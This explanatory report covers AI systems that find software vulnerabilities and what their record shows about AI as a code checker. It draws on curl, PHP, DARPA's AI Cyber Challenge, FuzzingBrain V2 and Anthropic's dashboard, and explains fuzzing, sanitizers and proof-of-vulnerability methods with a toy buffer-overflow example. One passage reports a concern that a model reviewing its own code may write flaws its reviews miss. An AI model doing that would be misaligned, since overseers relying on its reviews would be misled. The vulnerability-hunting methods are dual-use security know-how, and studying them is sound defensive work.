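# AI systems that find real software vulnerabilities, and what this shows about AI as a checker of code

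## Software flaws, ways of checking code, and the argument at issue

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the open-source programming language used by nearly 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reported that both flaws had existed for decades. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, researchers at the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find one of them.

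Since 2025, AI systems have found many such flaws in browsers, file-transfer tools and other software that people had reviewed and tested for years. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran a public contest in finding flaws, the AI Cyber Challenge. Some people conclude from this record that AI is getting good at checking code in general, so checking AI-written code can stay cheap as the amount of it grows. The record alone does not establish this, because finding a flaw in a program is a different task from establishing that the program is sound.

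### Bugs, vulnerabilities and CVEs

A bug is any flaw in a program, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do harm. The cause can be small, as in this invented example. A chat server lets each user send a display name, and the programmer has set aside 16 bytes of memory for it. Each message gives the length of the name as a number, then the name itself.

```
char name[16];                   // room for 16 bytes
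int n = read_length(message);    // the sender supplies this number
copy(name, message.text, n);     // copies n bytes, whatever n is
```

If Amina sends the number 5 and her five letters, the name fits. If somebody sends the number 400 and 400 bytes, the server copies all 400, and the last 384 overwrite the memory next to the name. That memory may hold another user's data, or the address of the instruction that the server will execute next. A sender who chooses the bytes carefully may be able to make the server run the sender's own instructions. The code is missing one line that would reject any n above 16.

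Suppose instead that the names come from a file that only the server's owner can edit. The same line is missing and a long name will still crash the server, but an outsider can't use the file to supply one. Unless there is some other way in, the flaw is a bug but not a vulnerability. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, calls such a finding "just a bug".

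Accepted vulnerabilities get an entry in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and each entry is called a CVE. The catalogue's managers authorise organisations to assign CVE numbers, and many of these organisations make the software in question. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a vulnerability is a weakness that somebody can exploit to damage confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (data change) or availability (the service goes down). Behaviour with no security impact should not count. The rules leave a good deal to judgement, and they also affect how faults are counted. If a copy runs past the end of its memory only because a number overflowed, the two faults count as one vulnerability. The number of CVEs therefore depends on people's decisions and can be smaller than the number of underlying bugs.

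The same distinction mattered in the PHP case. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that an outside audit had identified one of the two flaws in 2024. PHP's developers disagreed about repairs that might break other people's code and knew of no way for an attacker to run code through the flaw, and the work stalled. The reports they received in August 2026 made the full impact clear, and the repair became the security team's top priority. For that flaw, at least, the reports' new contribution was to show what an attacker could do with it.

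### Four ways of checking code

The oldest way to check code is for another person to read it. A reader of the chat server may notice that nothing compares n with 16. Readers can also ask whether the program does what its author meant, which is hard to automate. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says that elite security researchers find flaws that automated testing misses, largely by reasoning through the source code, but that the work is slow and few people can do it. A review produces a judgement, and its value depends on the reader's skill and attention.

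In static analysis, a program examines source code without running it. An analyser could trace n from the incoming message to the copy, find no comparison along the way, and print a warning. Static analysis can cover code that rarely runs. But it often cannot tell whether a worrying path through the program can ever occur, so it raises false alarms. A clean result from most analysers means only that they found none of the patterns on their list. Some can rule out one whole class of error, but usually with more false alarms. Stenberg told the Swedish electronics news site etn.se that curl's developers regularly run four conventional analysers and fix whatever they report. AI tools then found problems in code on which all four had reported nothing.

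AI reviewers fall somewhere between the human reader and the analyser. They can notice that code does something different from what the comment above it describes, as Stenberg observes, or that it contradicts the published rules of a network protocol. In effect, they infer some of what the program is supposed to do from the text around it. Many can also run the code, which is the third way of checking.

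Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers, which somebody has to supply. Fuzzing doesn't need those answers, because a fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and monitors it for misbehaviour. If the length field in the chat message is two bytes wide, it can hold 65,536 values, of which 65,519 are above 16, so a fuzzer that picks lengths at random will trigger the flaw almost at once. But a copy of 17 bytes may do no visible damage, so people usually fuzz with sanitizers switched on. Sanitizers are instrumentation that stops a program when it makes a known kind of error, such as writing outside its memory.

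Fuzzers have two blind spots. The first is code that few inputs reach. Suppose the length check is missing only for messages that carry a particular four-byte code. Random guessing would produce that code about once in 4.3 billion tries. Modern fuzzers improve on this by keeping and varying the inputs that reach new parts of the program, but Mozilla still describes their coverage as uneven because some code is harder to fuzz. The second blind spot is any error that doesn't cause a crash. If a payroll program rounds overtime the wrong way, a fuzzer could run it on a billion inputs without detecting the error.

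The fourth way is formal verification. Somebody writes a specification, which states what the program is supposed to do, and then constructs a mathematical proof that the program meets it on every input the specification covers. A computer checks the proof. For the chat server, the specification might be a single line stating that no message causes a write outside the 16 bytes. A proof of that line covers all 65,536 lengths at once. It establishes nothing else, so the server could meet the specification and still deliver messages to the wrong person. Cost has been the usual obstacle. Brucker (2016) remarks in *Dijkstra's Aircraft* that full verification is often too expensive, though people have managed it for complete operating system kernels.

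### Presence and absence

A single input that makes a program misbehave proves that the program has a flaw, and anyone can confirm this by running the program on that input again. But no number of successful runs can prove that the program has no flaws while some inputs remain untested.

The classic statement of this asymmetry comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ..." He reached this conclusion by asking how anyone could know that a circuit in his university's computer correctly multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The computer would perform practically none of these multiplications in its lifetime, but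 it had to be capable of every one because nobody could tell in advance which ones would be needed.

Faster hardware has not made it practical to test every input. A processor that did a billion multiplications a second would finish Dijkstra's list in about seven months, but current processors multiply 64-bit numbers, and testing all 2^128 pairs at that speed would take about 10^22 years. Security makes the problem harder, because an attacker searches for inputs on which a program fails, while Dijkstra's multiplier received only those that came up in ordinary use.

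Taken literally, the remark is too strong. Two tests are enough to show that a function accepting only "yes" or "no" is correct, and the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes this point for any function with a finite set of inputs. In practice, the set must also be small enough to test completely. Dijkstra was criticizing testing that treats a program as a black box, without examining how it works inside. In a companion piece, *On the reliability of programs*, he doubted that automatic generators of test cases would help, since they too would sample a negligible share of the possibilities. He proposed looking inside the program instead, and writing programs with a structure simple enough that a person can reason from a few cases to all the rest.

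An AI system that reads source code examines the program's inner workings, so Dijkstra's remark about testing does not by itself rule out trusting a program because such a system has checked it. But that trust would have to rest on the system's reasoning, not on the number of tests it has run.

### Precision and recall

Two ratios measure how well a checker performs. Suppose a program contains 20 flaws and a checker files 10 reports, of which 8 describe real flaws and 2 are false alarms. Its precision, the share of its reports that are real flaws, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its recall, the share of the program's flaws that it reports, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. If the user asks it to report anything even slightly suspicious, the same checker might file 60 reports and catch 16 of the flaws. Recall would double to 80%, but precision would drop to 27%.

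Which setting is better depends on what mistakes cost. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automated code reviewer that they trained at OpenAI, and they put the value of a single report as follows:

(chance it is right × cost it saves) − cost of a person checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

In an invented example, a real finding saves ten hours of later trouble, each report takes an hour to check, and a false alarm wastes two more hours. A report then saves an average of 8 − 1 − 0.4 = 6.6 hours at 80% precision, but only about 0.2 hours at 27%. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall for higher precision because, they argued, developers will bypass a reviewer that is slow or raises too many false alarms.

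This trade-off is reasonable for a tool that assists people, but it makes the absence of a warning weaker evidence that the code has no flaws. In the example, the precise checker misses 12 of the 20 flaws, while the noisy one misses 4.

Recall is also much harder to measure than precision. Anyone with enough time can work out precision by examining the reports, but calculating recall requires the total number of flaws present, which nobody knows for real software. Researchers instead use flaws that they have planted or that people have already found. Trębacz and colleagues used issues that people had already found, and they acknowledge that such a test cannot establish whether any new issues the reviewer reports are correct.

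### The argument and its premises

The argument from AI's record of finding vulnerabilities to cheap checking of AI's own work rests on four premises.

1. The flaws that AI systems report are real.
2. The growing numbers of them reflect better checkers.
3. A system that is good at finding flaws can also vouch for code.
4. The gain carries over to ordinary AI-written code, and it grows as fast as the writing of that code.

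If all four hold, automated checking can keep down the cost of verifying AI tasks as the tasks get longer.

The first premise is about precision and the third is mostly about recall, so good evidence for one may do little to support the other. The second can fail even if every reported flaw is real, because ten times as many people using the same tool on ten times as much code will find more flaws. As for the fourth, a fuzzer or an AI system looking for memory errors doesn't need to be told that writing outside the allotted memory is wrong, but recognizing that the payroll program's rounding is a mistake requires a specification or somebody who knows the overtime rules.

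The fourth premise also requires writing and checking to improve as tasks get longer, and a formula of Dijkstra's gives a rough idea of how much. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p^N. With p at 99.9%, a program of 100 components is entirely correct about 90% of the time, and one of 1,000 components about 37% of the time. For the larger program to reach 90%, p has to rise to 99.99%. On this simple model, which treats the components as independent, writing and checking must leave a tenth as many faulty components in the same amount of code for a task ten times as long to have the same chance of being entirely correct.

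In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz and colleagues come closest to defending the conclusion. They argue that writing a correct change to a program often takes a broad search, while refuting a proposed change usually takes only a well-aimed guess about what might be wrong and a check of that guess. Verification can therefore take less work than generation, and as models get better at writing code, their ability to verify it must keep up. However, confirming that a change is correct may take more work than refuting a bad one. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz says that the human ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it, and calls the alternative the "oh no zone". The alignment researcher Jan Leike expressed the underlying hope in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a model wrote an entire code base with many subtle bugs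 in it, people would struggle to evaluate it reliably, so Leike proposes having AI help them.

Mozilla offers the boldest support for the third premise. It argues in its essay that the defects in a program like Firefox are finite and that defenders are entering a world in which they can find them all. Its reasons are that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about its correctness, and that AI can now find every category of flaw that a skilled human can. If so, a scan that finds nothing would eventually mean that few defects remain. But Mozilla is writing about an established browser with a large security team, while Trębacz and colleagues are writing about reviewing new changes. Neither makes the whole argument, which requires that the success with old code carry over to new code.

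On the other side, Dijkstra's doubts about generated tests apply to any checker that relies on the number of inputs it has tried. Stenberg is enthusiastic about AI analysers but resists the conclusion for practical reasons. His *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) points out that fixing a problem may take longer than finding it, and that users then wait longer still for the fixed version, so making problems easy to find removes only part of the work. He also says that AI reviews at curl supplement human reviews and do not replace them.

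Some of the strongest reservations about the argument come from people who support it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Trębacz adds that OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, which raises the risk that the model will write code in ways its own reviews fail to catch. Mozilla predicts that defenders can find every defect, but concedes in a footnote that as AI does more of the programming, code may become too complex for humans to understand, and the complexity of bugs may then rise faster than the ability to discover them.

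## How AI systems find flaws and demonstrate them

Language models reading source code report many flaws that do not exist. AI systems for finding flaws therefore treat these reports as unconfirmed and test them by looking for an input that makes the program misbehave. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in enough detail to show how it gets from source code to a crash.

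### From suspicion to crash

In the chat server example, the length check might be missing only for group messages, which the server recognizes by a four-byte code. Any automated test of the server needs a harness, a small program that passes generated input to one part of the software. FuzzingBrain V2 starts with conventional static analysis, which lists the functions that each harness can reach. The system ignores functions that no harness can reach, because it could not demonstrate a flaw in them.

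A model then reads the reachable functions one at a time, since models given several at once tend to concentrate on some and overlook others. For each suspected flaw, it records the function, the type of error and the location. It describes the location by the code's logic, for example "in the branch for group messages, the copy does not compare n with 16". Sheng and colleagues avoid line numbers because models often invent them. The model is told to report liberally, so this step favors recall over precision.

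Another model merges reports of the same fault. A third checks the remaining reports to see whether input from the harness can reach the suspect code, whether an earlier check already makes the copy safe, and whether the description is accurate. It rejects a suspected flaw only when certain, because a failed attempt to trigger a flaw wastes little effort, while a real flaw rejected at this stage is hard to recover.

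Next, the system has to construct an input. A fuzzer would almost never guess the four-byte code, but the code appears in the source, so a model can copy it. The model writes a short program that assembles a group message with a 400-byte name. The system then runs the server on that message with a sanitizer switched on. If the sanitizer stops the server, the system has a proof of vulnerability. Otherwise, the model gets the output and tries again. After several failures, it also gets a trace showing which functions ran and where execution left the path to the suspect code.

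A flaw that the organisers of DARPA's contest planted shows why the trace matters. The program used the seconds of a timestamp to look up one of 60 table entries, numbered 0 to 59. During a leap second the seconds read 60, one past the end of the table. But a date check elsewhere rejected most leap seconds, and early attempts failed it. The trace showed that the flawed function was not running, so the model tried historical leap seconds until one passed the check. The search took 127 rounds. When Sheng and colleagues switched off tracing and the other tools that observe the running program, their system found 28 of the contest's 40 C flaws instead of 36, and only one of the 12 hardest instead of nine.

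Finally, the system has to remove duplicates, because one flaw can produce many crashing inputs. Most systems compare where the program crashed and which functions led there. If the comparison is too coarse, it merges different flaws. The contest included five overflows in a single function of shadowsocks, a network proxy. They differed only in their line numbers, and several common methods counted them as one.

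Most suspicions do not lead to a demonstrated flaw. On the 40 C flaws, FuzzingBrain V2 raised 1,277 suspicions, or 1,030 after merging duplicates. The examining model judged 96 of these likely to be real, and the system demonstrated 36 flaws, about one for every 29 distinct suspicions. Successful searches took 12 to 18 minutes on average and cost $19 to $35.

Sheng and colleagues make demonstration part of their definition of a vulnerability. A location in a program is vulnerable if and only if some input makes the program crash there, with a sanitizer detecting the error, every time the program runs on that input. This definition leaves out flaws that no sanitizer can detect. It also counts crashes that no attacker could cause, so Stenberg would call some of the "vulnerabilities" in this literature just bugs.

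### How models and fuzzers help each other

The examining model had rejected the suspicion that corresponded to one of the 36 flaws. The system still found that flaw because it also builds starting inputs for its fuzzer from rejected suspicions.

A model's near misses are useful to a fuzzer. If the model produces a group message with the right code but a harmless length, the fuzzer no longer has to guess the code and can quickly try different lengths. FuzzingBrain V2 adds every failed attempt to the fuzzer's pool, and the fuzzer works on it while the model prepares the next one. The fuzzer can also help the model. It records which parts of the program its inputs have reached, and this record can show the model where the fuzzer is stuck, so the model can write an input that gets past the obstacle.

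Sheng and colleagues measured both contributions by removing parts of the system. Without the fuzzer that runs and varies the model's own inputs, the system found 19 of the 40 flaws and none of the 12 hardest. Without the general fuzzer in the background, it still found 35 but took about twice as long. The test conditions were somewhat favourable, because they gave the system the harness and sanitizer that would expose each flaw, while the contest's teams had to search through all the combinations.

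### The AI Cyber Challenge

Forty-two teams entered DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and seven reached the final in August 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed that final from the organisers' database, the systems' source code and discussions with every team. The researchers include members of three finalist teams and of the company that organised the contest.

The seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, the systems could use the internet only to reach approved model services and get what they needed to build the software.

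The organisers copied 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java, and planted flaws in many of the copies. The smallest project had 16,000 lines of code and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, had 4.9 million. Most of the planted flaws imitated old ones but were new, so no model could have memorized them. Of the 63 flaws in the scored challenges, 33 could be anywhere in a project. The other 30 were in a set of recent changes, at most about 1,400 lines long, which the system received with the project. The organisers also supplied 301 harnesses. They did not score five other challenges because these had no harness, so the contest did not test whether a system could work out how to run unfamiliar code.

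A proof of vulnerability earned one or two points and a repair three to six. Teams could also score by judging warnings from static analysers and by correctly grouping their submissions about the same flaw. A last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. Wrong submissions reduced a system's score on a challenge only slightly, by about 6% if half were wrong and 13% if 60% were. These figures fit a penalty equal to the fourth power of the share that was wrong (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06 and 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). A system could therefore guess often without losing many points, and some did. On the scoreboard that the programme manager Andrew Carney presented (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*), about 90% or more of four teams' submissions were correct, but only 44% of Theori's were. Most of Theori's mistakes were in repairs, and it would have finished second without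 the penalty.

DARPA has published two success rates for the same result. Carney's slides gave 77%, or 54 of 70 planted flaws found. The current version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86%, still based on 54 found. According to an editor's note, the administrators had since determined that there were 63 planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, so 86% is the figure to use. It is the combined result of all seven systems, and no single system found all 54 flaws.

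The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java, while Zhang and colleagues list 25, ten in C and 15 in Java. Neither source explains the difference. DARPA was still reporting the flaws to maintainers when it made its count, so later analysis may have added some. Only two of the 25 entries describe an access outside a buffer. Many of the rest describe a program that ran out of memory, called itself too many times or overflowed a number. Whether an attacker could exploit such a fault depends on how people use the software.

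DARPA's most quoted cost, $152 per task, is an average over every successful submission, including repairs and several teams' proofs of the same flaw, so it is not the cost of finding one distinct flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws in DARPA's count, but that money also paid for repairs and for seven teams doing much of the same work.

### Why stability decided the ranking

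Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, almost 80% more than the second-placed team, the security firm Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to which systems kept running. Wireshark has 47 harnesses of about 21 gigabytes each, so compiling it took roughly a terabyte of disk space. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive until around the time Wireshark arrived, then almost stopped scoring, most likely because their disks were full. The scheduler of the last-placed team, Lacrosse, ran out of memory and never recovered. Even the winning system silently failed on every challenge from one Java project.

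A team could rank well below its skill at finding flaws. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs of vulnerability but finished sixth, because it lost most of its points for repairs to a bug in its submission software. The fourth-placed system had a simple design, and AI had written over 90% of its code. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system found 28 flaws, six of them previously unknown.

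A low score in the contest is therefore weak evidence that a system was bad at finding flaws. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system with only ordinary fuzzing and a basic repair agent would have placed in the top three if it had run reliably throughout.

### What the models added

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the planted flaws to separate the models' contribution from the fuzzers'. They did three runs, each giving every relevant harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and counted a flaw as findable by ordinary fuzzing if any run found it.

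| | C | Java | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Ordinary fuzzing could find | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the AI systems found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

More than half of the planted flaws did not require a language model. In C the share was three quarters, partly because the organisers deliberately made most of the flaws in Wireshark, shadowsocks and the Linux component systemd easy to find, to test repairs and the removal of duplicates. Those three projects contained 21 of the 40 C flaws. The 86% is therefore weaker evidence about difficult flaws than it seems.

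The 22 flaws in the third row are better evidence of what models can do. Zhang and colleagues credit the models because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways, and because three teams that combined basic fuzzing with models all found flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that supplied the recent code changes, so a model could read a short piece of code and work out how to trigger the flaw. Others required an input in a complicated format, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF containing a form, or an input that would still be harmful after the program decompressed or decoded it. A fuzzer's random changes to a compressed file usually just break it, but a model can write the harmful content first and then compress it.

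Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that longer fuzzing or better starting inputs might have moved some flaws from the third row to the second. But their test also favoured fuzzing, because they used only harnesses that they knew led to a flaw.

### What nobody found

Both C flaws in the last row were in curl. Triggering them takes an input that has gone through several exact transformations, such as encryption followed by a text encoding, and the models failed because their small errors accumulated from step to step. By May 2026, FuzzingBrain V2 had found both flaws, in 67 and 100 minutes, using newer models and with the right harness already selected.

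Zhang and colleagues attribute the Java failures to PDFBox, a library for PDF files, in which one harness led to six flaws that make the program hang or run out of memory. Hangs leave nearly identical traces, so the systems discarded different flaws as duplicates. An easily triggered hang also recurs constantly and keeps the fuzzer from reaching the code after it. No team tried to repair the first hang during the run so that the search could continue.

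The seven finalists together missed nine planted flaws, so if DARPA's count of 54 is right, ordinary fuzzing could have found two of the nine. Zhang and colleagues attribute such misses to mundane gaps in the systems. Some projects had an unusual build process, and one flaw showed up only under a sanitizer that several teams did not use correctly. Another caused a crash on the second run but not the first. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some systems ran it once, got no crash and discarded a valid proof.

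After the final, DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to look for flaws in important real-world software. By March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Finding these flaws is stronger evidence of practical value than finding planted ones, but the success rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many flaws the projects contained. The teams also had to adapt their systems to handle a wider range of inputs and to write reports for people instead of a scoring program.

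### Agents that build their own tests

The contest's systems were complex. Shellphish's fifth-place system had 53 components, and Trail of Bits used fixed workflows that called a model only where conventional tools fell short. In 2026 some researchers began to get results with much simpler systems.

At a security conference that year, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to look for flaws in the Linux kernel. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (Lynch, 2026) reproduces a script of a few lines, similar to Carlini's, that prompts the agent once for each source file. The prompt presents the task as a hacking competition, suggests looking at that file and asks for the most serious vulnerability. Changing the file each time keeps the agent from reporting the same flaw repeatedly.

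One of the flaws, which resembles the one in the chat server, had been in the kernel's file-sharing code since 2003. When one computer has locked a file and another asks for it, the server creates a refusal that includes an identifier chosen by the first computer. The refusal can be 1,056 bytes long, but the server stores it in a 112-byte space. In 2003 that space was big enough for the largest message the programmer meant to store, and the programmer noted that support for locks would come later. A test that sends messages from a single computer would never trigger the flaw, and finding it by reading the code requires understanding how the protocol works between two computers.

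Lynch counted five Linux flaws that Carlini had fixed or reported. Carlini had several hundred more crashes that he had not had time to check, and he did not want to send the maintainers unchecked reports. With older models he could find only a small fraction of what Claude Opus 4.6 found, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from the model, not the script. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reported in April that the file-sharing flaw had been fixed.

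Elaborate systems may still have an advantage. Sheng and colleagues also tested Claude Code on the contest's 40 C flaws, giving it the right harness and up to two hours of human guidance for each. It found 26, ten fewer than FuzzingBrain V2.

In *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*, Trail of Bits describes giving an OpenAI model a class of dangerous bugs to look for in zlib, without specifying a method. Experts have reviewed zlib, a compression library, so often that another reading was unlikely to find much. Earlier models with the same goal tended to read the code and flag whatever looked suspicious. GPT-5.5-Cyber chose fuzzing instead, on the grounds that reading was a poor use of its budget. In a day, it wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points, built versions of zlib with sanitizers, took starting inputs from the library's existing tests, and compiled variants containing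 code that the standard build leaves out. Trail of Bits estimates that this would have taken a skilled researcher weeks.

zlib already had a fuzzing harness, which passes random data to the library's file functions. The model's most productive harness instead put the library into legitimate states that arise only when the operating system can't accept data as fast as the program sends it. It found several flaws there. Trail of Bits is withholding the details until the maintainers have released repairs, and it did the work in partnership with OpenAI, so outsiders can't yet check how serious the flaws are.

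Writing harnesses is one of several jobs that used to limit automated testing. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) identifies another, writing oracles, which are tests that distinguish correct behaviour from incorrect, and argues that agents can now write both for a whole code base. An agent might write a rule that no user can read another user's messages, and then search for an input that breaks it. This would let agents demonstrate errors that no sanitizer detects. Agents can also start from known bugs and reason their way to similar ones. A system described in *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) found 40 bugs this way in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, though three were duplicates. Several were logic errors that fuzzing and static analysis struggle to find, and two of the 40 received CVEs.

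### What a proof of vulnerability proves

The AI Cyber Challenge also provides a small comparison between judging a flaw and demonstrating it. The organisers sent the systems 13 warnings in the style of a static analyser, eight of them valid and five not. Shellphish had models judge the warnings and got nine right. 42-b3yond-6ug did much the same and got ten right. Trail of Bits and the Fuzzing Brain team relied mainly on matching a warning to a proof they already had. They made no mistakes, but this method could only confirm warnings, and they never rejected one. Team Atlanta also used proofs, and although the proofs were sound, it wrongly matched some of them to two of the invalid warnings.

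A proof of vulnerability shows that a program makes a specific error on a specific input. Its value depends on the harness and on the rule that defines the error. In the contest, both came from outside the system: the organisers supplied the harnesses, and the sanitizers enforced general rules about memory and arithmetic. An agent that writes its own harness may call a library in a way that no real program would. GPT-5.5-Cyber produced a crash in zlib this way, but dropped it as extremely unlikely to occur in real software. If an agent also writes the rule, a violation shows only that the program broke the agent's rule, and somebody still has to decide whether the rule is right. But a harness and a rule are usually short, and a person can check them without following the reasoning that led to the input.

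Once those are settled, the truth of the finding doesn't depend on how reliable the finder is. FuzzingBrain V2 was wrong about most of its 1,030 suspicions, so a maintainer who received only those would have had good reason to ignore them. But it also produced 36 crashing inputs, and a maintainer could run each one and see the error, whether the input came from an excellent model, a poor one or a lucky guess.

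## Whether a reported flaw is real

A crashing input shows that a program made an error, but usually not whether an attacker could cause that error in practice or how much harm would follow. People often use a single word, such as "confirmed" or "valid", to answer all three questions, which is the main reason published success rates for AI systems range from 11% to 94%.

### Three verdicts on one report

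The first question is whether the program misbehaves. A sanitizer can settle this for the chat server's unchecked copy. If nothing crashes, somebody has to compare the behaviour with the documentation or a protocol standard, and may find that the program behaves as specified. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. Three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the curl team counted them as false alarms.

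Whether the misbehaviour is a vulnerability depends on what an attacker can reach, which maintainers usually know best. In September 2025 a researcher reported a flaw in curl's code for file transfers secured with Kerberos, a login system. The report was accurate, but Stenberg recalls in *A new breed of analyzers* that the code was broken for other reasons, so nobody could reach the flaw. The flaw got no CVE, and the project removed the feature.

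Projects also judge how much a vulnerability matters, usually by rating its severity as low, medium, high or critical. The rating depends on what an attacker gains and how many people run the software in a way that exposes them.

A working attack proves that a bug is a vulnerability, but calling a flaw "just a bug" often means only that nobody has thought of an attack. This was the case with the PHP flaw that an audit had identified in 2024.

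### The flood of worthless reports

For a time, many AI-written vulnerability reports described errors that did not exist. curl had paid rewards for vulnerability reports since April 2019, and language models made it easy to produce a plausible report without understanding the code. LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software, describes how Stenberg tried to deal with the problem. He added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that the rewards would stop on 31 January 2026.

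By then curl was also receiving good reports from AI systems. The first came from Google's Big Sleep team in August 2025, and in the following weeks two researchers with AI-powered analysers sent lists totalling more than 400 suspected problems. The maintainers merged about 50 fixes from the first list, which had about 200 entries. The rest included some false alarms and many minor issues that they didn't think were worth changing. Since good and worthless reports arrived in the same months, the fact that a report came from AI was a poor guide to its quality.

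The worthless reports have since almost disappeared. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from late 2026, Stenberg dates the change to spring of that year and calls the new problem a high volume of good reports. All of the hundreds that arrived in recent months involved AI to some extent. The rewards ended and better models arrived too close together for curl's experience to show which mattered more. Reports now often include an input or a short program that triggers the problem. Preparing one used to be hard work for a researcher, and Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two.

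### Errors that crash nothing

AI systems can compare code with its comments or published standards, and in this way they find many errors that no sanitizer can detect. *A new breed of analyzers* contains several examples from curl.

One reported flaw in curl concerned telnet, an old protocol for remote logins. Telnet uses the byte value 255 to mark the start of a command, so a sender must write that byte twice when it appears in data. curl inserted some user-supplied values, such as the terminal type, without doubling the byte, so the other computer would have read part of the data as a command. curl's code doesn't state the doubling rule, so the analyser had to know the telnet standard to find the flaw.

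Another reported flaw concerned TFTP, a simple protocol for transferring files. A client should note the address and port from which the server first replies and ignore packets from anywhere else. curl accepted packets from any sender, so somebody else on the network could have inserted their own data into the file.

Comments in the code are a less reliable standard. An analyser found that a comment described a function argument as optional, although the function always wrote to it and would crash without it. The mismatch was real, but the code was right and the comment needed correcting. Stenberg adds that an outdated comment can lead these tools to report errors that don't exist.

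Some of the most serious flaws Anthropic's models have found are of this quiet type. Anthropic's public records (2026) include a flaw in the chat platform Rocket.Chat that let outsiders bypass the login and gain administrator powers. Several others are in wolfSSL, a cryptography library. One made the library accept a forged digital signature if both numbers in the signature were zero. Another let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview built a working attack that could have let someone run a fake banking site that looked genuine to visitors.

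A forged certificate can prove that a vulnerability is real even though nothing crashes, because anyone can check that the library accepts it. The forgery breaks the rule that only the holder of the right key can produce a valid signature, and that rule comes from the standard, not from the model.

These errors also limit how much a change of programming language could help. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most reads and writes outside a program's allotted memory. curl is written in C, which is not memory-safe. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026 by November, Stenberg counts only 14 that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented.

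The proportions are very different in Anthropic's public list, where about seven in ten CVE records concern memory errors. Many of the listed projects are written in C and may have had less testing than curl, in which the Mythos scan in May found no memory errors. A crash is also easier to confirm than a broken rule, so any bug-finding effort that relies on confirmation will tend to collect crashes, and the mix of flaws in its list will partly reflect how people searched.

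### What Anthropic's dashboard counts

The largest public record of AI findings is the dashboard where Anthropic tracks its models' search for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Its counts as of 2 November 2026 cover a year of work.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models produced a candidate | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms judged it valid | 6,009 |
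| Anthropic reported it after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Anthropic reported it directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Maintainers responded to the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched it, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that no one has examined yet. Six security firms working with Anthropic try to reproduce the candidates they receive, decide whether each bug is real and rate its severity. They judged 6,009 of 6,376 candidates valid, or 94.2%, which Anthropic calls its true positive rate.

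According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the term includes duplicates, meaning real bugs that somebody had already reported, and findings that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because the bug lies outside what the project tries to defend against or in code that outsiders can't normally reach. A maintainer might call many of these bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Anthropic counts them because the firms decide before the maintainers have seen the report, and only the maintainers can say what they will fix. Anthropic describes the rate as one rough indicator and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take time to appear.

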